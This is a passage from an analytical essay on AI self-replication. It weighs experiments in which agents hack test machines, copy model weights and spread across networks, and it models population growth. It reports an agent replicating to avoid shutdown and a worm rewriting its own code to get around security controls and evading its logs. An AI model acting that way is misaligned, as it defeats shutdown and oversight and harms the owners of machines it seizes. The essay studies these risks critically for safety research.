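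Defenders can break this independence, because someone who finds one copy can study it, warn others what to look for and close the route it used. These steps shorten the lives of copies not yet found. In an extreme case, the discovery of any copy leads to the removal of all of them. If each copy then has a 1 per cent chance of discovery in each generation, a population of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of ending in the next generation, a population of a hundred has a 63 per cent chance, and a population of a thousand is almost certain to end. Growth therefore makes the line more likely to end, which is the opposite of its effect when copies are removed independently.

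Actual defence would fall somewhere in between. The copies share the same weights and harness, which should help defenders find them. But Air and colleagues point out that companies routinely transfer large models for legitimate reasons, and they found that their agents set up each copy a little differently and used several methods to move the files. Finding one copy might therefore expose only some of the others.

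A warning can still lower R without removing any copies. If it prompts the owner of an easy machine to fix it and make it a hard one, R in the original example falls by 0.028. Nine such fixes are enough to bring R below 1. The copies already running would then be less likely to succeed in their remaining attempts, and the population would shrink as they stopped.

Dependence between copies can also help them survive. They might tell one another which machines are easy to copy themselves onto, or keep a few copies dormant so that a sweep misses them. The branching process does not account for such cooperation, so it would overestimate the probability of extinction.

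### Palisade's simulator

Palisade Research, the group behind Air and colleagues' hacking experiments, built a public simulator to show how a population of agents might grow if they spread as effectively in the real world as in its tests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the measured replication times and success rates to model a chain of copies, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. Starting from Claude Opus, it projected 13,000 copies within twelve hours.

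Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same number. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and twelve hours contain sixteen rounds of 45 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt per round, succeeds 81 per cent of the time and never stops, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,270. The total is very sensitive to round length. Hour-long rounds give about 1,200 copies, and half-hour rounds give 1.5 million. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate to 72.5 per cent and the total for 45-minute rounds to about 6,100.

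If copies never stop and never run out of targets, each keeps making more, so any success rate above zero produces exponential growth. The measured success rate affects only how fast the number of copies grows. Opus 4, an earlier Claude model, succeeded in 6 per cent of its runs, but by the same arithmetic it would reach 13,000 copies in about five days.

Over twelve hours, assuming an unlimited supply of targets affects the projection more than assuming that no copies are removed. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so adding removal at that pace would barely change the projection. To bring R down to 1 by removal alone, defenders would have to remove copies after an average of about 56 minutes. By contrast, if only 1,000 suitable machines were in reach, the projected population would exceed that number in under nine hours. With an unlimited supply,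 the same growth would produce more than two trillion copies after a day and a half.

The supply must also consist of machines that are as easy as the one in the test and have already been located. In the hundred-machine example, every machine would have to be easy and be replaced as soon as a copy takes it. An agent that needed a week to find each candidate and succeeded with one in ten would make about 0.14 copies in a ten-day lifetime, even if its skill on easy machines matched the simulator's figure.

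Using Claude's success rate for every generation is also a problem because Claude installed Qwen in the experiments, and Qwen succeeded in 19 per cent of its own first-step runs. If the original Claude agent keeps its rate of 81 per cent and all its descendants have Qwen's rate of 19 per cent, the same sixteen rounds give about 66 systems. The projection of 13,000 requires a Claude agent that can obtain and install Claude, which none of the runs tested.

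The Decoder reports that Palisade's researchers call the figure an upper limit, not a forecast, and stress that the test machines had weak defences and that the agents knew which ones to attack. They say hardened defences in the real world would stop most attempts immediately. They also expect these barriers to weaken as AI agents get better at hacking, although AI may help defenders too.

Anthropic projects much slower copying on poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. On 12 October 2026 it published experiments on small models that might copy themselves onto such devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic expects these systems to replicate slowly but to be hard to shut down, because they would have no central off switch. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent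 self-replicating AI* gives the company's estimate that a population would at first take roughly a day to double. The projection of 13,000 copies in twelve hours implies a doubling every 53 minutes. At Anthropic's estimated initial rate, reaching that number would take about two weeks.

A long doubling time doesn't imply that R is close to 1. A copy that makes ten others over several months has a high R but spreads slowly at first, which would give defenders more time to find it. Household devices could also ease the shortage of targets. If a small model can run on many kinds of cheap hardware and work out how to use an unfamiliar device, it can copy itself to machines that a larger model couldn't use.

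## Experiments that ran a chain of copies

A population's reproduction number depends on how often copies succeed in copying themselves. The most direct way to find out is to let some copies try. Researchers at Fudan University and Palisade Research have done this with chains, in which the first system makes a copy, that copy makes another, and so on.

### The Fudan studies

In 2024 Pan and colleagues began with two computers on a local network, each able to run a compressed version of a large model. An agent on one copied itself to the other. For security, the researchers then moved to a single isolated machine with eight graphics processors. They ran ten trials with each of two agents, telling the agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", so any copy ran alongside its parent. An agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine trials, and one built on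 Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five.

In three trials the Llama agent never worked out how to replicate. For example, it might not realise that a copy needs a running model, or it might start a dummy program instead of the model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model server because it suspected that the server was blocking the new one. This also ended the agent, which was a risk of putting parent and copy on the same machine.

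The researchers then tried the longer instruction, which told the agent to replicate and to tell its copy to replicate too. They report successful cases with both models. They describe the first system starting a copy and sending it the instruction, but don't report the number of trials or how often the copy went on to produce a working copy of its own. Within weeks, a critic writing on the forum LessWrong, in *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, raised the lack of statistics and also thought the task rather trivial, since it took about 30 steps of the command-line work that language models already do well.

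If copies succeed as often as the originals did, about 81 per cent of the Qwen chains and 25 per cent of the Llama chains should reach a second copy, so counts from even ten trials of each would have given a rough check. One reason to expect lower rates is that the isolated machine could run only two full-size systems at once. If the chain ran there at full size and the original kept running, the original and its copy would have filled the machine, leaving no room for a second copy to run.

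In another scenario, the researchers added a few lines of code to the agent's start-up script, instructing it to replicate before being shut down. When someone tried to shut it down, it replicated first, and the copy's start-up script contained the same lines. The instruction can reach every later generation because it is copied with the files. But each system would normally make only one copy, when it was being shut down, so the population would never grow. The test ended with the copy running, before anyone tried to shut it down.

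The group's 2025 study covered many more models but provides less information about chains. Pan and colleagues found that the success rate for a single copy rose from 10 to 70 per cent as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They also report successes on target machines with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space. These results support the identical-copy argument because they suggest that the models have some ability to adapt. The paper's additional scenarios do not include a chain. The group's project page, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, lists one in which an AI replicates and "asks the replica to further populate", but again gives no counts.

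### Palisade's results, hop by hop

Air and colleagues counted most of their attempts. They call each copying step a hop. They ran most of the experiment on simulated machines, which are isolated compartments of a real server that look like separate computers to the agent. One machine held the agent, and the other held a purpose-built website with a single planted weakness and no defences. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of the machine and start a second agent, which would copy the model across and get it running. The researchers split the work between two agents because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the whole job could exceed that limit.

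After a success, the researchers saved an image of the target machine exactly as the second agent had left it. They loaded this image as the starting machine for the next hop and gave it a new target with a different weakness. The basic test of success was still only that the copy answered requests. The results for their largest Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B, were:

| Hop | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Success rate (95% confidence interval) | Refusals | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
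|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 47 | 19% (10–33%) | 77 of 124 | 7% |
| Second | 10 of 114 | 9% (5–15%) | 0 of 114 | 9% |
| Third | 6 of 94 | 6% (3–13%) | 327 of 421 | 1.4% |

Copies replicated ten times at the second hop, and copies of copies replicated six times at the third. Each hop had a new weakness that the prompt did not describe, so they were not just repeating their parents' steps.

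If every generation had the original's 19 per cent chance of copying itself, three hops in a row would succeed about 0.7 per cent of the time, or once in 140 chains. Multiplying the three measured rates instead gives about 0.1 per cent, or once in 930. Both estimates are rough, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.1 to 3.4 per cent for the constant rate and from about 0.03 to 0.3 per cent for the measured rates.

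The original succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, and the copies at the later hops succeeded in 16 of 208. Luck is not a very good explanation for this fall. If the original and the copies had the same underlying chance of success, a gap at least this unusual would occur about 3 per cent of the time. But their underlying chances may have differed for reasons unrelated to being a copy.

The most obvious reason is that the targets changed. Air and colleagues report no runs in which the original attacked the second or third target, so its success rate against them is unknown. If it also succeeded only 9 per cent of the time against the second target, the target would explain the whole fall at that hop. If it succeeded 19 per cent of the time, the more likely cause would be the state in which a parent leaves its copy. A few dozen runs of the original against the later targets would have helped to separate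 these explanations.

Refusals make the comparison harder still. The model refused 62 per cent of the time at the first hop, never at the second and 78 per cent of the time at the third, with the same weights throughout. Air and colleagues attribute the high figure at the third hop to the target's name in the prompt, so they introduced an alternative target. Even with refusals left out, the remaining runs may not be comparable from hop to hop, because the researchers used 22 versions of the prompt and the ones that avoided refusals may have differed between hops. With refusals counted as failures, the success rate was slightly higher at the second hop than at the first, and the chance of three successes in a row drops to about one in 11,000.

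Starting later hops from saved successes was a sensible way to measure how often a working copy makes another, since waiting for complete chains would have taken thousands of runs. But it meant the runs were not independent. Only nine first-hop runs succeeded, so many of the 114 second-hop runs must have started from the same saved copies. If one of those copies had a badly configured installation, every run that started from it had the same handicap. The confidence intervals are therefore too narrow.

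Each run had one target, so a system could make at most one copy, and the average was far below one. At the second-hop rate, a copy would have to try about 11 similar machines, on average, to produce one working copy. At the third-hop rate, it would need about 16, or 70 if refusals count as failures. If a failed attempt took no longer than the 30 to 60 minutes of a successful one, 11 attempts would fit into half a day, so the main limit would be finding 11 suitable machines.

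### Where the later hops failed

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, with the share of those that had reached the stage before:

| Stage | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Took control of the target | 30 (64%) | 107 (94%) | 90 (96%) |
| Started the second agent | 15 (50%) | 57 (53%) | 29 (32%) |
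| Found the model's files | 12 (80%) | 49 (86%) | 24 (83%) |
| Got the weights onto the target | 9 (75%) | 22 (45%) | 16 (67%) |
| Started the model | 9 (100%) | 14 (64%) | 12 (75%) |
| Got a response from the copy | 9 (100%) | 10 (71%) | 6 (50%) |

The copies broke into machines more often than the original did, probably because the later targets were easier for them. All of the decline in successful copying came after the break-in. Once the original controlled a machine, it produced a working copy 30 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for its copies and 7 per cent for the copies they made.

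At the first hop, agents failed most often at starting the second agent. This is surprising, because the prompt contained the command for doing it, with only the login details to fill in, and told the agent not to stop until it had done so. Half of the originals that had control of the target never started a second agent. Copies at the second hop failed about as often, as one would expect from identical systems, but copies at the third hop failed more often. The third hop also had by far the most refusals, so some agents that didn't refuse at the outset may have become unwilling later, but the counts can't confirm this.

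The first hop and the later hops differ most clearly after the weights have arrived. All nine first-hop runs that reached this point ended with a working copy, compared with 16 of 38 at the later hops. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because in chain runs Air and colleagues credited the last stage only if the copy also launched the next agent. But that can't explain why 12 of the 38 runs never started the model.

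The trouble could have come from the model or from its surroundings. A more skilful model does fail far less often between taking control of a target and producing a working copy. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus faced the first target in the same set-up, and all of them took control of it almost every time. Opus 4 then transferred the weights in 8 of 36 runs and produced 2 working copies. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs and produced 6 working copies, and Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36 and produced 29.

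Limited skill can explain why Qwen's success rate was low at every hop, but not why it fell, because every hop used the same weights. Unless the fall was luck, it must have come from something that changed between hops, such as the target, the wording of the prompt or the installation the parent left behind.

Parents left different installations, each with its own folder locations, start-up scripts and configuration formats. The copies still found the model's files about as often as the original had, but these differences could have made the files harder to move or start. A parent could also give its copy a smaller context window than its own when setting up the serving software. The copy would then have identical weights but lose track of a long task sooner. That possibility fits the researchers' remark that failures after the second agent had started usually came from overflowing context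 windows or from transfers that timed out. They give no counts for either cause, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether a copy failed because it was badly set up or because its target was more difficult.

Air and colleagues conclude that copies "mostly retain the agent's capabilities". The evidence supports this well for breaking in. For the stages that turn a captured machine into a working copy, the evidence fits equally well with copies that are as able as the original but work in worse conditions.

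### Chains that ran themselves

In most of these runs, the parent supplied the weights and harness, but the researchers' software loaded the saved copy and gave it its task at each hop. Air and colleagues also tested a version in which the second agent itself launched the next agent on the new machine. This produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs with the largest Qwen model and in 1 of 16 with a smaller one, Qwen3.6-35B.

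The researchers describe the self-driven rates, both about 6 per cent, as close to the first-hop rates of the standard runs. The standard rates were 19 and 13 per cent, about three times and twice as high, but the samples are too small to establish a difference. The confidence intervals for the self-driven rates run from 2 to 20 per cent for the larger model and from 1 to 28 per cent for the smaller. These rates count runs that reached a working copy and do not show how many of the agents launched from those copies went on to replicate.

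The strongest piece of evidence is a run with Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor. The researchers rented four machines from commercial providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started an agent on the Canadian machine with one prompt and did not intervene again. The agent took over the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. Each step exploited a different weakness, and each parent forwarded the prompt to its copy and launched it. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per step.

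Nobody restored a saved success or restarted an agent during this run, so the main complaint about the simulated chains doesn't apply to it. It shows that three consecutive replications can happen without human intervention, but not how likely they are. Air and colleagues write that they launched the agent once, but this describes how the run began, and they don't say whether other attempts at the four-machine chain failed.

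The number of attempts matters because the same model succeeded in 16 of 48 non-refusing runs against the first simulated target. At that rate, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, or once in 50 if refusals count as failures. If the researchers succeeded on their only attempt, either they were lucky or the model did much better on these machines than on the simulated one. If they needed thirty attempts, the result is about what we would expect from the simulated runs. They have published records of their experiments online, which may show how many attempts they made.

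Claude's 81 per cent success rate is weak evidence about how chains perform, because the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen rather than copies of themselves. If Claude Opus 4.6 makes the first hop and Qwen3.5-122B makes the next two at its measured rates, all three hops succeed about 0.45 per cent of the time, or once in 220 chains. That is four times the rate for a chain that starts with Qwen, and all of the improvement comes from the first hop.

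### Help given once and help given at every hop

People helped in all of these experiments, as they have to in any controlled test. Some kinds of help pass from parent to copy, so people need to give them only once. Other kinds have to come again for every new copy. In Palisade's experiments the help was as follows:

| What people supplied | How often |
|---|---|
| The weights and the harness | once |
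| Permission to run any command without approval | once, through the harness settings and the prompt |
| The prompt, including the command for starting a second agent | once in self-driven chains, otherwise at every hop |
| A reachable machine with a planted weakness | at every hop |
| Login details stored where that weakness exposed them | at every hop |
| Suitable graphics processors and disk space on that machine | at every hop |
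| An address entry that led the agent to the next target | at every hop |
| A restart from a saved success | at every hop in most runs, never in self-driven chains |

One-time human help doesn't count against a claim of recursive replication. Someone has to build the first system and tell it what to do, and a prompt that each system passes to its copy takes the same effort to write however long the chain is.

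Every agent was prompted to attack a machine called "target-1", which would ordinarily have sent each copy after the machine it already occupied. Air and colleagues avoided this by setting the name on each machine to the address of the next one, so they could use the same prompt at every hop. This also meant that the copies did not have to find a target themselves, and the researchers did not test whether they could do that at scale.

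The targets themselves contributed more. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two high-end graphics processors, so it could not have run on a machine with an ordinary processor, however weak the machine's security. The smaller models needed only one graphics processor of that kind. Every target also stored login details for the whole machine where an intruder on the website could read them. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real websites rarely do this, and that an attacker would usually need further steps to get from the website to the computer underneath.

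Help that grows with the number of copies is renewed help, even when people provide all of it in advance. Nobody intervened during the run, but the researchers had already prepared four machines, choosing, renting and weakening one for each copy. A chain of ten copies would have needed ten such machines.

Outside a laboratory, carelessness may leave machines just as vulnerable, since the kinds of weakness that Air and colleagues planted turn up regularly in real software. A copy would still have to find a vulnerable machine, whereas in these experiments the researchers had chosen a target for every copy that replicated.

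## Experiments that followed populations of copies over several generations

Each system in a chain makes at most one copy of itself, so chain experiments can't show whether a population would grow. In 2026 two groups, one mainly at the University of Toronto and the other at Anthropic, published experiments in which a system could spread to as many machines as it was able to.

### The Toronto worm

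Guan and colleagues released their worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, meant to resemble a company's mixture of servers, workstations and smart devices. The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed nothing to detect or resist an intruder. The worm used a downloadable model small enough to run on one data-centre graphics processor. Each of the fifteen runs began with a single agent that had no information about the network's layout or weaknesses, and lasted seven days without human help.

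On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them. The runs reached an average of 5.1 generations, and two reached a seventh generation.

A line that began with one system and produced twenty copies in five generations must have had a reproduction number above 1 for at least part of the run. If no generation had been larger than the one before it, there would have been at most five copies. If the reproduction number had been constant, it would have been about 1.5. It was probably higher early in the week, because copies made near the end had little time to copy themselves.

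The average number of copies per system is a misleading measure of whether systems that have copied themselves will do so again. An average run had 20.4 copies and 21.4 systems, including the first, or 0.95 copies per system. But any population that starts with one system has one fewer copy than it has systems, so this average is below 1 however fast the population grew.

The Toronto worm spread mainly through repeated attempts. A single attempt to take over a machine succeeded only 44 per cent of the time, and two-thirds of the failures came from faulty code, often when the plan was sound. A copy that failed could move on to another machine, and other copies could try the one it had abandoned. Nothing removed the copies, so even an unlucky one could keep trying until the week ended. Palisade's agents had one target per run, so they could not move on to another after a failure.

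Spreading was slow, taking seven days for about five generations, or well over a day each, compared with 54 minutes per step in Palisade's four-machine chain. Guan and colleagues explain that each target took hundreds of requests to the model, and they say the slower pace would give defenders more time than an ordinary worm does.

The network also made targets unusually easy to find. Every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, and every machine was vulnerable. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, the worm would have needed 330 machines within reach to have as many targets, and it would have had to tell those 33 from the 297 secure ones. The researchers say their experiment did not test whether it could do this.

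### Whether growth slowed as easy machines ran out

Guan and colleagues report that the Toronto worm's growth was "initially linear" and slowed as its population approached the size of the network and it encountered the difficult machines that remained. Epidemic models predict instead that growth will speed up before a shortage of targets slows it.

The averages give only a rough idea of how much the worm's spread slowed. It reached half the network in about five days, or 3.3 machines a day. If "reached" means that a machine carried a copy, the worm gained about two machines a day over the last two days. If it means that the worm had taken the machine over, it gained 3.3 a day, the same as before. Either way, the worm was still gaining machines when the week ended.

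The straight line at the start is surprising, since ten copies should take over machines faster than one. Perhaps the copies took the easiest machines first, so the remaining targets got harder as the number of copies grew. The copies may also have been competing for processors. All fifteen runs shared a pool of thirty, which could handle about ten requests at a time for each run. Once a run's copies were sending more than that, an extra copy would mostly have made the others wait.

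These explanations have different implications outside the laboratory. A shortage of machines that are easy to break into would slow any worm, but a worm short of processing power could speed up again if it found and captured more processors.

Attempts succeeded 72 per cent of the time against machines with the easiest category of weakness and 34 per cent against those with the hardest. The researchers included three machines with weaknesses that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read published information about these weaknesses while it was running. Its attempts to take full control succeeded 15 times out of 17 on one machine, 13 out of 23 on another and 13 out of 27 on the third.

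By the end of an average run, the worm had correctly identified about eight more weaknesses than it had exploited. It still had known targets, but many of them were hard for its model to exploit. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of the coding errors that caused most failures. More machines on the same network would then be easy to exploit.

An attack can also damage a machine without capturing it. Some attempts failed because the target was already unresponsive or degraded, probably from an earlier copy's attempt. A second copy with the same skill would then face a harder task than the first.

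But spreading sometimes made machines easier to take. The researchers set up several machines so that a password found on one would open another. Copies shared the passwords they found, so one copy's success could make a difficult machine easy for all the others. The copies also reserved targets so that two of them wouldn't work on the same machine, and skipped machines that already had a copy.

### Copies that borrowed their reasoning

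Of the 33 machines, 28 had no graphics processor and so could not run the model. The worm could still install its harness on those machines and send requests to a model running elsewhere. These installations lacked the weights, so they were not copies in the strict sense. Here, "copy" has the looser meaning of any running instance of the worm.

The researchers didn't have enough processors to equip fifteen networks at once, so in the main runs they designated five machines in each network as having one and served every request from a shared pool. None of the roughly twenty copies in an average run had to get its own model working, including those on the five designated machines.

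Each copy sent its requests to its parent, which passed them up through earlier generations to the first machine, and that machine passed them to the pool. A copy in the fifth generation depended on four intermediate copies as well as the first machine. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to redirect requests to other captured processors if one failed, and they argue that it has no single point of failure. In the main runs, however, all reasoning passed through the first machine. No defenders were present, so the runs did not show what would happen if someone switched that machine off.

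The researchers tested full installation separately, on the five machines with real processors attached. They gave the agent administrator access to each machine, so it did not have to break in. It then had to install the worm, get the model running and start a copy that used that model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 51 to 82 per cent). Ordinary installation, with a borrowed model, succeeded in 30 of the same 32.

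All 32 attempts started from the original attacking machine, so they measured how often the first system could make a self-sufficient copy, not how often such a copy could make another. The copies that spread for five generations borrowed a model, and self-sufficient copies were tested for only one generation. Concluding from these results that self-sufficient copies can spread for five generations requires an inference like the one in the identical-copy argument.

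That inference may well be right for a network with plenty of suitable processors. On this network, the worm could have made at most five self-sufficient copies, because only five machines could hold one. If it had captured all five and tried once to copy itself onto each, succeeding at the measured rate, it would have made three or four copies.

A population can keep growing for a while without more self-sufficient copies, but its members have to share the available processing. One processor in the pool could serve about three or six requests at a time, depending on its type. If a worm had one captured processor and twenty dependent copies, many of them would be waiting for answers. If a defender found the processor, all twenty would stop unless they could reach another. Counting copies alone would therefore overstate the population's robustness.

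The worm also relied on tools for copying itself. The model often made errors when installing software on an unfamiliar machine, so the researchers added tools that carried out the standard steps, and the model handled only the cases where those tools failed. With this help, the worm started a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it took over. Palisade's agents did so after 30 per cent of their first-hop break-ins, but they also had to move and start a large model.

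The tools, unlike the pool of processors, were part of the harness and were included in every copy, so the identical-copy argument applies well to them. But the 88 per cent figure measures the model and tools together, and the same model would probably do much worse in a simpler harness.

### Anthropic's tests on household devices

In an October 2026 study, Anthropic examined whether a model could spread without a data centre by running on cheap household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the company tested parts of the process separately. One experiment tested whether a model could spread across a network, and others whether models could run on unusual or very cheap hardware.

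The network had eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and could be accessed without a password. An agent began on one of them, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other downloadable model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, although the smaller ones could do individual steps. They could also ask a larger model for help, but they failed to make useful requests.

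GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model about one-ninetieth of its size, on each device. So GLM-5.2 did the planning but did not copy its own weights, and the model it installed was much weaker.

Palisade's Claude agents had also installed a weaker model, Qwen, but Qwen could sometimes continue a chain. Llama's presence on all eight machines does not show that Llama could have taken the worm to a ninth. If someone had switched off the GLM-5.2 server, the eight installed models would have remained, but there is no evidence that they could have spread further. The original's success rate is a particularly poor guide to the offspring's here, because the original's most important part, GLM-5.2, was not copied.

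The hardware experiments used smaller models. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from small circuit boards to data-centre processors. This is useful evidence of adaptability, but getting a model running is only one step in replication.

Anthropic also ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters on fifteen television boxes that cost about $55 each. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that no single box had enough memory, so each ran a piece of the model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

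With this arrangement, a parent would need to capture fifteen machines to make one copy. If one capture attempt in ten succeeded, each copy would take about 150 attempts. The new copy would also depend on all fifteen machines staying connected, unless it had spares.

Anthropic estimated that, on these boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours. If each copy set up one other at a time, a population using Qwen would take at least about 28 hours to double, even if every attempt succeeded. That is closer to the "doubling time of days" that Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes from the company than to the estimate of roughly a day in Digital Trends.

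Limited computing power would also restrict what even a large population of copies could do. Anthropic considered a fleet as large as Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. With fifteen devices per model, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but their combined output would match that of only about 40 high-end data-centre processors.

### What the critics dispute

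Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, called the network experiment "engineered to succeed". His reasons, Nolan reports, were that Anthropic's own testing software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the researchers had deliberately removed the login requirement. Kurtzer added that even with this help, the experiment failed to demonstrate its main claim.

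Kurtzer's objection about the instructions matters least, because the identical-copy argument is about ability. His point about access is stronger, because the researchers had left every target open, whereas a worm on the internet would have to find an open device for every new copy. He is also right to object to the headline if it means that a small model can copy itself between household devices, because GLM-5.2 did the planning from a separate server.

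Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech raises similar doubts in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026). He considers the method of entry trivial, notes that the network was an imitation, and calls the term "self-replicating" "somewhat of a misnomer". He also thinks the study did not show adaptability "in a compelling way". Adaptability is the main thing a language model would add, since the Mirai botnet spread through household devices in 2016 without any AI.

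Bailey's last objection is more persuasive about breaking in than about setting up. Breaking into a network of identical open devices takes little adaptation, but Qwen's success on eight types of hardware does show some ability to adapt once it has access. The Toronto study is much better evidence of adaptability in breaking in, because its worm faced many different systems and weaknesses. However, that worm's model needed a data-centre processor, so its success doesn't show that a model on a television box could do the same.

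Other experts disagreed about how worrying the study was. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting technical paper. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned, saying there might be no single place to shut down a worm that ran across many devices without a central service. His concern is reasonable for a future worm, but the one in Anthropic's network test depended on a central service, the server running GLM-5.2.

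Anthropic acknowledged several of these limits. Freedom Bunker quotes it as calling the result with open access an "upper bound on real-world success". Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not publicly shown a replicator spreading between real consumer devices. Digital Trends quotes it as calling its vision of agents running on all kinds of hardware "a prediction that goes beyond our experiments".

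The warning that small replicators may be months away is based on an estimate by Anthropic, which extrapolated from past improvements on a general index of AI ability that a model of about 30 billion parameters could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. If one does, the same model could be both the planner and the model it installs, and the identical-copy argument would apply far more directly. But Tom's Hardware points out that a more capable model of this size would still be very slow on cheap devices. It would also have to fit on them, and a single device could not hold even the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

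### What copies inherit besides the weights

Anthropic's experiments with notes give a reason to expect more from a copy than from its parent, although borrowed reasoning and weaker models give reasons to expect less. When instances of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for later ones, the success rate at set-up rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, according to Centrum.cz. Digital Trends puts the fifth generation's rate at 84 per cent. The weights stayed the same, but later instances could learn from what earlier ones had tried.

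Gains of this size could determine whether a population grows. If R starts at 0.7 and the other steps of replication stay equally difficult, raising set-up success from 45 to 84 per cent would raise R to about 1.3, and the population would tend to grow. Raising set-up success only to 61 per cent would leave R at about 0.95, and every line would still eventually die out.

Better notes would also reduce the time that a copy has to survive. If each set-up attempt takes 28 hours and succeeds 45 per cent of the time, a copy needs an average lifetime of about 62 hours to produce one offspring. If 84 per cent of attempts succeed, it needs about 33 hours. These figures assume that failures take as long as successes and that every other step takes no time and always works, so a real copy would need longer in both cases.

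This experiment doesn't show that whole replications become more reliable with each generation, because only set-up success rose. Palisade's success rates fell from one hop to the next, although its targets also changed. Notes are likely to help most when the next machine resembles the last. They could also do harm by passing on a parent's mistakes about a machine. The Toronto researchers had to add automatic checks to stop their worm from acting on false conclusions about the access it had gained, and an agent without such checks might write those conclusions into its notes.

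The Toronto copies also inherited information. A new copy learned from its parent which targets remained, and it could use passwords that other copies had found. It might therefore take over a machine that the original had failed to break into, even if it was no more skilled. Descendants may succeed more or less often than the first system did, because they may know more than it did, depend on machines it didn't need, or run a weaker model.

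Some of the Toronto copies also changed their harness. Guan and colleagues had not told the worm to improve itself, but several times it rewrote its own code after failing to take over a machine or copy itself there. Some changes were attempts to get around local security controls. The researchers could no longer rely on the worm's logs as evidence, so they checked the machines directly to confirm which carried copies. They also kept the containment controls outside the machines that the worm could take over.

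The worm transfers its own code when it replicates, so a change one copy makes to that code could pass to the next. Many such changes would probably do nothing, and some would break the program. But a change that helped the worm replicate would tend to become more common, because copies with it would leave more offspring. Hintze's point that exact copying rules out evolution holds for the Toronto worm's weights, but the worm's code could vary, and so could the notes in Anthropic's experiment.

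## Tests of the separate steps: credentials, accounts and money

The copies in the Toronto experiment shared the passwords they found, and a new copy could use a password just as well as the copy that had found it. Much of what gives an agent access to machines and services is harder to pass on. A copied password opens an account only while the company that runs the account accepts it, and the company can stop accepting it without touching the agent's files.

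*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between AI agents, sums this up as "capability is not authority". It advises firms to record what an agent can do separately from which wallets, accounts and keys it holds, how much it may spend and who can revoke its access. The identical-copy argument concerns capability. Whether a copy also has its parent's authority depends on the kind of access:

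| What the parent uses | What a copy of its files gets | What ends the copy's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, harness, notes | its own full set | deleting that copy |
| A password or a paid model account | shared use of one account | one revocation, for all copies at once |
| The key to a cryptocurrency wallet | shared use of one balance | any copy, or the owner, spending the money |
| A short-lived access token | access for minutes or hours | expiry, unless the service will renew it for the new machine |
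| A key held inside a security chip | nothing, because the chip never releases the key | does not apply |
| An account opened with an identity check | at most, shared use of that account | closure of the account; a new one needs a new check |

A short test can miss these differences. If an agent receives a one-hour token and then takes 54 minutes to replicate, the average in Palisade's four-machine chain, its copy starts with six minutes left on the token. The test will count the copy as a success because it answers a greeting, but the copy can't use the token to replicate itself.

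If twenty copies share one model account, the provider can also stop all twenty by closing it. This is close to the extreme case in which finding one copy removes every other. A shared credential can also help defenders find the copies. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne looked for malware that uses language models by searching a large collection of submitted files for model providers' keys. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most were harmless leaks, but some belonged to real malware, which could stop working if a provider revoked its keys.

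### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested many of these steps separately in RepliBench, a set of tests that it published in April 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, worked backwards from an agent replicating across the internet to the abilities it would need, and divided them into four domains:

- obtaining the model's weights from wherever its developer keeps them
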